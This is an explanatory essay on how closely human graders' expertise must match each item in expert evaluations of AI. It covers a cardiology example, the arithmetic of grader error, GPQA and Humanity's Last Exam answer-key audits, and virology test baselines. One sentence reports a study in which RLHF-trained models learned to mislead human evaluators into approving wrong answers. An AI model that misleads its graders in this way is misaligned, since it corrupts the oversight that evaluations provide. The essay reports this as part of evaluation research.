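# Matching graders' expertise to the subject of each item in expert evaluations of AI

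## What it means to match a grader to an item

Developers and researchers often evaluate an AI system by giving it questions and asking people who know the subject to grade its answers. Almost anyone can grade simple arithmetic, but a question in medicine or research mathematics needs an expert. Even then, few doctors could check answers in every part of medicine. Matching graders to items means choosing, for each question, a grader whose specialty is close enough to its subject. This choice can change the system's score, and therefore what people believe about the system.

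A case from cardiology shows the difficulty. Some people inherit a faulty copy of the LMNA gene, which damages the heart muscle and can cause a fatal rhythm disturbance before the heart has weakened much. An implanted defibrillator can prevent the death by shocking the heart back into rhythm. For heart-muscle disease without blocked arteries, doctors have long considered a defibrillator when the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat, is 35% or lower. European guidelines set a different test for LMNA carriers, as Tetaj, Segreti and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Risk Cardiomyopathy Genotypes and Arrhythmic Risk*. Under these guidelines, doctors should consider the device once the estimated five-year risk of a dangerous rhythm reaches 10% and the patient has at least one cardiac abnormality, such as an ejection fraction below 50% or a block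 in the heart's electrical conduction. Carriers make up 5–10% of patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, the form of heart-muscle disease in which the heart enlarges and weakens.

Suppose an AI system receives the record of a carrier with an ejection fraction of 45%, a conduction block and an estimated risk of 12%. It answers that there is no reason to consider a defibrillator yet, because 45% is well above 35%. The answer is fluent and based on a real rule, but it is wrong. A family doctor may know neither threshold and have to judge the answer mostly by how sensible it sounds. A general cardiologist knows the 35% rule well and may think the answer is right for that reason, although some would know the exception. A specialist in inherited heart disease sees LMNA in the record and expects the answer to use the other rule.

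The patient's record, the question and the system's answer make up one item. Each of the three doctors is a grader, a person who judges whether an answer is right or how good it is. Inherited heart disease is a subfield of cardiology, meaning a part of the discipline whose members share methods and literature. The match level is how close a grader's expertise is to an item, and there are five levels.

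| Match level | Grader for the LMNA item |
|---|---|
| Other field | The family doctor, if "field" means cardiology |
| Same field | The general cardiologist |
| Same subfield | The specialist in inherited heart disease |
| Same exact topic | A specialist who studies LMNA carriers in particular |
| Author of the work | A researcher who built the risk score on which the right answer depends |

A matched grader specializes in the item's subfield, and a broad-field grader works in a different subfield of the same discipline. These labels mean little until someone defines how broad the field is. If the field is all of medicine, for example, a family doctor counts as being in the field for any medical item.

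How closely a grader's expertise must match an item also depends on which quality is being judged. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) suggests that judging a research paper's originality may take deep knowledge of the state of a specific field, while a wider group can often judge whether its methods are sound, unless they are rare. Similarly, the family doctor could judge whether the answer to the LMNA item is clear.

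*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Stanford that comes close to this example. Two general cardiologists assessed the records of each of 107 patients, most of them referred with suspected inherited heart-muscle disease. One worked alone and the other had help from AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A subspecialist in inherited heart disease then judged each pair of assessments without knowing which was which. The general cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed nothing in 93.5% of cases. The subspecialists found content missing from 17.8% of the assessments written with AMIE's help and from 37.4% of those written without it. The 93.5% describes AMIE's own output, while the 17.8% describes what cardiologists wrote after seeing it, so the two figures don't prove that generalists overlook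 omissions. They are consistent with the idea that graders notice more when their expertise is closer to the subject, but measuring that effect would require graders at both levels to judge the same answers.

### Four jobs for experts

Experts can do four jobs in an AI evaluation, one of which is judging answers, and a statement that "experts took part" can refer to any of them. A person's expertise may be close enough to an item's subject for one job but too distant for another.

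Writing items takes a sense of where a subject is easy to get wrong, which a person can lack while still answering other people's questions very well. The two skills can also differ in language models. In *League of LLMs* (2025), models wrote programming questions for each other. OpenAI's o3-mini did well on the other models' questions, but its own were among the easiest for them to answer.

Someone also has to confirm the answer key, which records the correct answers that graders score responses against. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, four to six experts independently answered each question to produce the reference answers. The panel included gynecologic oncologists, gynecologic surgeons, fertility nurses and orthopedic surgeons with general medicine training. A question about ovarian cancer would be in the gynecologic oncologists' subfield but outside the orthopedic surgeons'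 field, unless the field is defined as medicine as a whole. A mistake in the key does more harm than a single grader's mistake because it affects every response scored against it.

Setting a human baseline is a different kind of work. Here experts answer the items themselves, so that readers can compare the system's score with a human one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment in experimental research, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. It still paid each of them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The paid reading suggests that even direct experience left some distance to close. (The science exams GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which come next, bear on how much experts lose when they answer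 outside their field.)

Experts also judge the AI system's output, as the three doctors do in the LMNA example. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts read answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks and marked whether each answer met each criterion in a list. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but agreement alone does not establish that the graders are right, because two graders with the same gap in their knowledge can both accept the same wrong answer.

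### Why good answerers can be poor judges

Organizers often pick judges by their ability to answer the questions, which overlaps with the ability to judge answers. Judging can be harder, because a person who answers needs only one method that gives the right result, while a judge has to follow someone else's reasoning, perhaps by a method the judge would never have used, and notice where it goes wrong with a finished answer already on the page. In other cases judging is easier. For example, checking that two large numbers multiply to a given product is far easier than finding them.

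The best human evidence here comes from radiology. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in it. Each physician received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two, rated the advice, and then gave their own diagnosis. The radiologists were much better at rating bad advice as bad, but such advice harmed their own diagnoses about as much as it harmed the other physicians'. Radiologists performed roughly 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the others roughly 38% better.

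Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians read purported proofs and saw them mix formal reasoning with informal argument and worked examples. Their approach depended on the area of mathematics and on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, found that research mathematicians sometimes disagreed about the validity of even short proofs.

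Language models allow a cleaner comparison because one model can both solve and assess the same items, though the results are only an analogy for people. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve problems and, separately, find the first wrong step in a supplied solution. Knowing the answer helped on the harder of two problem sets, where GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it had not. But across both models and both sets, accuracy was 73–97% on solutions without an error and only 5–10% on solutions with one. The low figure may understate the models' ability to grade, because a model scored nothing if it described the mistake correctly but attached it to the wrong step, as happened in one of the published examples,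 and a grader can reject a wrong answer without naming the exact line where it fails.

In *S2J* (2025), all the models tested judged about equally well when the prompt included the correct answer, so much of the difference between judges came from not knowing the answer. Without it in the prompt, models often misjudged solutions to problems they could solve. If people are at all similar, a reliable answer key can substitute for some of a grader's expertise in the item's subject, and matching matters most where no key exists. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge whose own competence is near guessing cannot give usable verdicts, and that competence above that level does not guarantee them.

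### How a poor match distorts a score

The effect on a score is a matter of simple algebra. Let r be the true share of the system's answers that are right. Let s be the probability that the grader passes a right answer, and t the probability that the grader rejects a wrong one. Right answers that pass make up r·s of the total. Wrong answers slip through with probability 1 − t, which adds (1 − r)(1 − t). The measured success rate is therefore

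measured rate = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Passing a wrong answer is a false acceptance. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a grader with s = 0.9 passes 54 of those 60. If t = 0.9, the grader also passes 4 of the 40 wrong answers and reports a success rate of 58%. If t = 0.6, the grader passes 16 of the wrong answers and reports 70%. The 12 extra points come entirely from wrong answers that the second grader failed to recognize.

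The same two graders would report the following for systems of different quality (all the numbers are illustrative):

| True rate r | Measured, t = 0.9 | Measured, t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.875 |

A grader who cannot spot errors inflates the scores of weak systems most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models that act as judges, but the algebra holds for any grader. The paper shows that the measured rate is too high when r is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t) and too low when r is above it. With s = 0.9, that threshold is 0.5 for the sharper grader and 0.8 for the other. Poor grading also shrinks the measured differences between systems, because the formula multiplies any real difference by s + t − 1. Moving from a true rate of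 0.60 to 0.80 adds 16 points to the measured rate with the sharper grader and only 10 with the other.

The physicians in Gaube's study show roughly this pattern. Radiologists and other physicians both rated accurate advice highly, which corresponds to a similar s, but only the radiologists rated inaccurate advice as poor, which corresponds to a higher t. A close match lowers the risk of false acceptance but doesn't remove it, since 28% of the radiologists still gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received inaccurate advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians.

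Distance can lower s as well. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), an earlier study of AMIE, describes a 69-year-old patient with a subtle form of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. AMIE suggested this diagnosis, while a general cardiologist reported a vigorously pumping heart with some obstruction to the outflow. If that cardiologist had been grading AMIE, they might have marked a right answer wrong.

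If s and t are known, one can work backwards. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978:

r = (measured rate + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

For the second grader this gives (0.70 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.60, the true value. But the correction is fragile, so an organizer can't rely on hiring whoever is available and correcting the score afterwards. Someone who believed that t was 0.7 would get 0.67 from the same data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small, as it is for a badly matched grader. When s + t − 1 is zero, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the true score can't be recovered from the grades. Estimating s and t also requires a set of answers already correctly labeled as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that such labels exist and that people either agree on them or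 have a rule for settling disputes. In a narrow subfield, the only people who could supply those labels may be the matched graders the organizer was trying to do without.

A person's t is also not fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people approve of. Evaluators approved the later answers more often, although those answers were no more correct, and they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. A value of t measured on one system may therefore be too generous for the next.

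Matching matters less when errors are crude. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three blinded evaluators compared answers from physicians and from ChatGPT 3.5 to 70 real questions about drug treatment. One evaluator had a year of professional experience, one had four, and one was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23. All three preferred the physicians' answers and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. The study is limited by having one grader at each level and a model from 2023, but it is a useful check on the LMNA example. A specialist is worth the extra trouble for errors that look right to everyone else, and many of the older chatbot's errors were obvious to non-specialists too.

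### Three questions for any case

Three questions make it possible to compare evaluations as different as a cardiology trial and a mathematics exam.

- How did the organizers establish the match? They may have relied on a job title, a list of publications, the grader's own word or a test, and many reports say only "expert". Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, a report that calls its human baseline "expert" must state the participants' specific domains of expertise.
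- What changed as graders came closer to the item? The most informative evidence has graders at different match levels judge the same answers, ideally with the truth known from elsewhere, so that a change in s can be told apart from a change in t.
- What did the closeness cost? Money and waiting time are the obvious part of the price, and a small pool of possible graders is another.

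## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: experts inside and outside their field

The most widely quoted figures on how much worse experts perform outside their own field come from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a science exam. Rein, Hou and colleagues at New York University and Anthropic published it in November 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. "Google-proof" means that a capable person should struggle with the questions even with a search engine.

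To check this, the organizers gave each question to two other experts from its discipline and to three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, as Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues report in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The outsiders each spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average, or over 670 hours in total, so lack of effort doesn't explain their low score.

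The experts' score rises to 74% under a more generous count. According to LabIndex, a tracker of AI benchmarks, this count excludes clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards, but according to Zollicoffer and colleagues, it excludes flawed questions. If LabIndex is right, 74% may be too high, because an expert who has just seen the official answer may concede a mistake too easily.

Guessing raises both groups' scores. Someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If people either know an answer or pick one at random, and k is the share they know, their accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k). Solving for k gives

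k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

By this formula, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The experts' score was roughly twice the outsiders' before the correction and more than four times as high after it. But the formula's assumption is crude, because someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time and look more knowledgeable than they are, while someone who falls for a tempting wrong option can do worse than chance.

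### What the gap measures

GPQA tested whether people could answer questions, which is a different task from judging someone else's answer. The results page *GPQA Diamond* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, includes a typical physics question. Two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A physicist knows that a short-lived state has no single exact energy, but a spread of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

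A biologist might not think of this relation, but could look it up and check the division if an AI system's solution used it. They would have more trouble with a solution that applied a real formula where it doesn't hold, because noticing the error requires knowing physics. So the outsiders' 34% doesn't estimate how often they would grade correctly. The two numbers are also on different scales, since a grader who only has to choose between "right" and "wrong" can be correct half the time by guessing.

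GPQA also compares whole disciplines. A geneticist and a microbiologist both count as in-domain for any biology question, so some experts worked in the question's subfield and others only shared its discipline. The published averages don't show how many of the experts' mistakes came from questions outside their subfield, so the gap between 65% and 34% is of little help to an organizer choosing between a general physicist and a specialist in quantum optics. A finer breakdown may be possible, because the documentation in Inspect Evals' *GPQA* shows that the questions carry subdomain labels such as "genetics" and "quantum mechanics". A later virology test narrowed the baseline to each person's own specialty.

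The size of the gap also depends on the design. GPQA's question writers tried to write questions that outsiders would miss, with wrong options that would look plausible to them. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of questions from graduate courses, because an outsider could look up many of the answers in ten minutes. GPQA shows that it is possible to write science questions on which half an hour of searching barely helps an outsider, but not how common such questions are among those people ask AI systems.

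### The Diamond subset and its circular baseline

Most reported GPQA scores refer to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three outsiders did. Because the organizers chose questions that showed a gap between experts and outsiders, nobody can use the same people's answers on Diamond to measure that gap.

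If all questions were equally hard and each outsider had a 34% chance of answering any of them correctly, at most one of three outsiders would be right on about 73% of the questions (0.66³ + 3 × 0.34 × 0.66²). On the questions that pass this test, the outsiders' average accuracy would be only about 20%, even with no change in their ability, because the rule removes the questions on which they happened to do well.

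Selection also raises the experts' accuracy on Diamond. If the rule were applied strictly, their accuracy would be 100%. LabIndex gives it as 81.3%, which suggests that the organizers let in some questions that an expert at first got wrong, perhaps when the expert later recognized the mistake. That is still far above the 65% on the full set, and selection alone could produce much of the difference. Some sites accidentally avoid these circular figures by reporting the full set's results as Diamond's. For example, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% and 34% for Diamond.

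A fair baseline needs people who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group for *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of the o1 model. Experts with PhDs answered the Diamond questions, and o1 beat them with 77.3% on a single attempt. The text of the announcement doesn't include the experts' score, but *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, an extract from a news report published by Human Progress, puts it at just under 70%. The exact figure in circulation is 69.7%, which 138 right answers out of 198 would give. Inspect Evals credits this figure to the GPQA paper, probably by mistake, since it fits OpenAI's group and none of the paper's own figures. OpenAI also used 70% as the expert baseline in a later announcement.

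| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with web access | All 448 | 34% | 0.12 |
| Experts in the same discipline | All 448 | 65% | 0.53 |
| The same experts, generous count | All 448 | 74% | 0.65 |
| The same experts | Diamond (198) | 81.3% | 0.75 |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond (198) | 69.7% | 0.60 |

The new group scored almost 12 points below the validators on the same subset. Selection may have inflated the validators' score, which would explain the drop, but the two groups may also have differed in ability or effort. The 69.7% still can't be treated as a pure measure of matched experts, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't state whether each person answered only questions from their own discipline. It also reports no new group of outsiders, so only the expert side of the gap on Diamond has a new figure.

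AI systems have since surpassed all of these figures. By September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's list with 95.45%, and 96 of the 138 models on it scored above 69.7%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because so many score near the top. Exaggeration by developers doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' lead, since Epoch AI, a research organization, found no significant differences between its own measurements and the scores that eight developers had published or endorsed.

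A score of 95.45% on GPQA Diamond means 189 right answers and 9 misses, so at this level mistakes in the answer key matter about as much as mistakes by the models. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had new experts recheck Diamond and marked 7 of its 198 questions as unreliable after those experts disagreed with the question writers. LabIndex relays a higher estimate that about 8% of the questions, or some 16, may be invalid. Some of a model's misses could therefore be better answers than those in the key.

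Models can help find suspicious questions, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to rank items by how likely their keys were to be wrong, and flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analyzed. On these questions, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same "wrong" option. The stronger models may have found the right answer, or they may have fallen for a trap that the question's writer set for outsiders. The paper treats GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts can't reliably decide between these explanations.

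### An answer key reviewed in five minutes

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it as a harder successor to exams that AI systems had mastered. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors in more than a hundred subjects, from ecology to Biblical Hebrew. Contributors supplied an answer and a written solution with each question.

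An automatic check first gave each question to several leading language models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed to give the author's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the organizers allowed one model to answer correctly, in case it had guessed. Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and chose which questions to review within their own domain. This matching is loose, because a "domain" can be as broad as biology. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and the organizers told reviewers to prioritize questions that nobody had reviewed yet. That spreads the work, but it may also draw people toward subjects with few suitable reviewers. For the second round, the organizers picked reviewers whose earlier feedback was especially good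 and thorough.

Reviewers had to consider whether the answer was a plausible response to the question. They did not have to check it further if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organizers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. The scoring scales in both rounds mostly concerned difficulty, originality and form, although a reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "unsure".

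So a question could receive a high score from an expert in the right subfield without anyone having worked out the answer. The reason is the time that review takes. Reviewing 13,000 questions once would take about 1,080 hours at five minutes each, but 13,000 hours at an hour each. The organizers acknowledged this limitation. After the release, they opened a "bug bounty" in which members of the public could report wrong answers and serious errors in the questions. They checked the reports themselves, consulting the original author where appropriate.

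### The audits

The bug bounty ended on March 21, 2025, and the final 2,500 questions appeared on April 3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. In July, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for biology, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers when compared with published research.

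*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using its literature-search agent Crow and some independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

Published work that contradicts an answer is strong evidence against it but not proof, because papers can be wrong or describe slightly different conditions. The organizers had also selected questions on which language models disagreed with the key, so an AI auditor based on a language model may also disagree with it, both where the key is wrong and where such models share a misconception. The human experts were a safeguard against this, so the audit's reliability depends on how well their expertise matched the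 questions.

Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures in a later version of their paper. Before the release, they had audited two samples of 300 questions each. They used the first to find common types of bad question, which they removed or revised throughout the exam, and the second to estimate how many bad questions remained. The second audit, in which the question writers could answer any objection, gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions. After FutureHouse's audit, they ran another review, of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a rate of about 18%.

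| Review | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Answer incorrect or misleading against the literature | About 29% |
| HLE's organizers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| HLE's organizers | The same subset | Disagreement under a process with several reviewers and an author's reply | About 18% |
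| HLE's organizers | 300 from all subjects | Disagreement after the author's reply | 15.4% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about how many reviewers must object before a question is flagged. When one objection was enough, the organizers' own rate on the health and science subset was 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Using that rule catches more wrong answer keys but also flags some correct ones. Three careful reviewers who each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions would together flag about 14% of them, if their mistakes were independent.

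The organizers want several reviewers partly because, in several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and it confirmed the official answer. These reviewers shared a field, but only one was close enough to the exact topic. The organizers also point out that some questions draw on their writers' own laboratory experience, which an outside reviewer can't easily find in print, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option listed.

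These are fair points, but each makes the question's writer harder to contradict. The writer has the closest match level and may be the only person who knows why the answer is right. The writer also stands to lose credit if the question is removed. An answer based on unpublished experience could be correct, but it is of little use in a machine-scored exam if nobody else can confirm it.

It is also unclear how well the expertise of the organizers' auditors matched the questions. In one passage the paper describes students from top American universities who fully solved a sample of questions, and in another it describes expert reviewers from leading research universities. If these were the same people, some may have missed mistakes in questions outside their subfield, in which case the 15.4% figure would be too low. Auditors working outside their subfield can also raise false objections, as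 the case of the decades-old paper shows, so the figure could instead be too high.

The most extensive correction so far comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and labeled the other 689 uncertain. To decide which questions to accept unchanged, they combined outside experts' judgments with repeated attempts by several AI models, and their own experts made the final decision. For the revised questions, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, which then went through another expert review.

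More than 668 of the answers, or 27%, were probably right, because the reviewers accepted questions conservatively and also looked for faults in the wording and the written solutions. Ten of their 19 categories of defect concern the solution and four concern the final answer, and a bad solution can still end in the right answer. The change in scores is a better guide to how much the faults mattered. Eight leading models gained 7–10 percentage points on average on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

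That figure is in line with the earlier audits, but it isn't fully independent of the models. AI systems helped check and repair the questions, which could have moved some answer keys toward what models tend to answer. The organizers of HLE have announced their own version, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly, and FutureHouse has released a smaller set of vetted questions.

### Poor matching, bad incentives or haste?

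None of these audits measured how much of the error came from each cause. The evidence still makes some explanations more likely than others.

The incentives probably caused many of the errors in the answer key before any reviewer saw a question. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone who wrote an accepted question. To qualify, a question had to draw answers from the models that differed from the key. A very hard question could do this, but so could a wrong key, whether through carelessness or an honest mistake, because a model that solved the question correctly would appear to have failed.

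The effect can be large even if few authors make mistakes. Suppose the author's answer was wrong in 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer, so nearly all of these would pass the filter. They would then make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, so the filter would have raised the error rate more than fivefold. The real numbers may differ a lot, because authors could submit several versions of one question. If reviewers then accepted questions without checking their answers, about 16% of the answers in the finished exam would be wrong.

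Haste explains why so many of these errors could survive. GPQA also matched experts to questions only by discipline, but its experts had to answer each question themselves. Later checks put the share of bad questions at about 4–8% in GPQA's Diamond subset, which kept questions the experts had answered correctly. The estimates for HLE are 15–29%. If matching by broad discipline were the main problem, GPQA should have suffered from it as well.

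The comparison is imperfect because HLE covers far more subjects than GPQA and often goes into narrower topics, where a general expert is less useful. GPQA's stricter rule also excluded more than half of its 448 questions from Diamond. Some of those may have been good questions outside the validators' subfields. A strict check by badly matched experts can therefore produce an answer key with few errors but also remove the most specialized questions from the exam.

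Poor matching seems to matter most for questions that remain in dispute after careful review. Zhai and colleagues labeled each of their 689 uncertain questions, 28% of Humanity's Last Exam, with the kind of specialist needed to resolve it. The share that a matched grader could resolve must be smaller, because some of the questions depend on unstated assumptions and some come from subjects outside the sciences, where the team was more cautious about making repairs.

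A direct test would give the same HLE questions to reviewers inside and outside each question's subfield, with half of each group allowed five minutes per question and the rest allowed an hour. Until someone runs this test, the most likely explanation is that the incentives led people to submit many questions with wrong answers, and the five-minute rule let many of them through. Better matching alone would have done little to prevent this, because a specialist who doesn't work through the problem can miss the same mistake as anyone else.

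## Virology tests tailored to each expert's specialty

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam matched experts to questions by broad discipline. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, gave each expert a set of questions tailored to their specialty. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, wanted to know how well AI systems can help virologists troubleshoot failed experiments, because such help could speed up vaccine research but also help someone misuse a virus.

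SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test written by virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was, and the organizers dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

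For the human baseline, virologists named the areas they knew best, and each answered a subset of questions from those areas. Nobody received a question they had helped write or review, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If the virologists described their own expertise accurately, they were all at least at the same-subfield level.

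The experts averaged 22.1% on the questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions they had answered.

### Scoring the model on each expert's questions

The 94% figure is a fairer comparison than the gap between 43.8% and 22.1%. The model's 43.8% covers all 322 questions, while each expert's score covers only one subset, and some subsets may be harder than others.

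An invented example shows how much this can matter. A test has 50 questions on topic A and 50 harder ones on topic B. A model gets 60% right on A and 20% on B, or 40% overall. Two experts answer the questions on A, and a third answers those on B.

| Expert | Topic | Expert's score | Model, whole test | Model, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Second | A | 55% | 40% | 60% |
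| Third | B | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Judged by its overall score, the model beats only the third expert. When it is scored on just the questions each expert answered, it beats the first two and loses to the third, so the share of experts it beats rises from one-third to two-thirds. Using the overall score makes specialists in easy topics look too strong and specialists in hard topics look too weak.

Scoring the model and the expert on the same subset solves this problem, but luck can strongly affect scores on a small subset. When SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 another biology test in April 2026, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone who usually gets 20% of such questions right has a 4% chance of getting both right.

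The virologists' scores also varied widely around the 22.1% average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test and ranked in the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the experts did at least as well as the model on their own questions. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 52% and beat all the experts, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.5's successor did too, scoring about 54%.

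### Strict scoring and the other baseline of 40%

Experts scored only 22% on questions in their own specialty, largely because of the scoring rule. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to select every true statement and no false ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a company that develops openly available models, confirms that there is no partial credit, so an expert who judges six of seven statements correctly scores zero on that question.

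Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgments are independent. The chance of getting a question with n statements right is then

score = pⁿ

With seven statements per question, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to a probability of p = 0.81 of judging each statement correctly, and o3's 43.8% corresponds to p = 0.89. So o3 could double the experts' score by being right about 8 more statements per hundred. The experts' true accuracy per statement may be below 81%, because a person's mistakes probably cluster in questions they don't understand, and the same number of mistakes then makes fewer questions wrong. Guessing also helps far less than it does on GPQA. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the seven statements would get fewer than 1% of questions right, so comparing the virologists' 22% with the 65% that GPQA's experts scored is misleading.

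A second human baseline shows how much the format matters. OpenAI tests its models on a related set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on this set. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the set in almost the same words but gives 22.1% as the score of the median expert in the field.

The results most likely differ because the 40% comes from a version in which people chose a single answer. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, which covers an earlier product, states that OpenAI ran the 350 questions in this format. If each question had four or five options, the correction for guessing used for GPQA would lower 40% to 20–25%.

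GPT-4o's results support this explanation. The same document gives the best score as 62%, an "uplift of 21 %" over GPT-4o. If that means percentage points, GPT-4o scored 41%, almost exactly the human average. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o beat 53% of the matched experts on the VCT, which has a stricter rule, so it was again near the middle. The model's position relative to people barely changed between the two formats, while the human score fell by almost half.

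Other differences may have contributed to the gap. The 40% describes an "average human" and the 22.1% a "domain expert", so the groups may not have been equally well matched to the questions, although a closer match should raise scores. The questions may also have changed, since OpenAI replaced an out-of-date virology evaluation in 2025 on the advice of outside reviewers. A model that scored 35% would fall below the average human baseline but above the expert one, so a human score is only useful alongside the format that produced it.

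### What the experts were agreeing with

SecureBio thinks o3 beat nearly all the specialists because leading models benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", having learned from the writing of a great many specialists. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. Individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than SecureBio had expected, and the leading models were surprisingly good at it. Strict scoring can't explain o3's lead, because it lowers everyone's score.

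On this view, a competent virologist can often miss the official answer. Each question has seven statements, so a specialist who agrees with the consensus on 95% of statements, and has a defensible reason for disagreeing on the rest, would match the official answer on only 70% of questions.

Results from another laboratory test make SecureBio's explanation more plausible. OpenAI gave 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures to 19 scientists with PhDs. The median scientist scored 42%, while the group's consensus scored 54%. Pooling the answers of several matched virologists on the VCT would test the explanation more directly. If their pooled score came close to o3's, the model's advantage would be mostly the advantage a group has over an individual.

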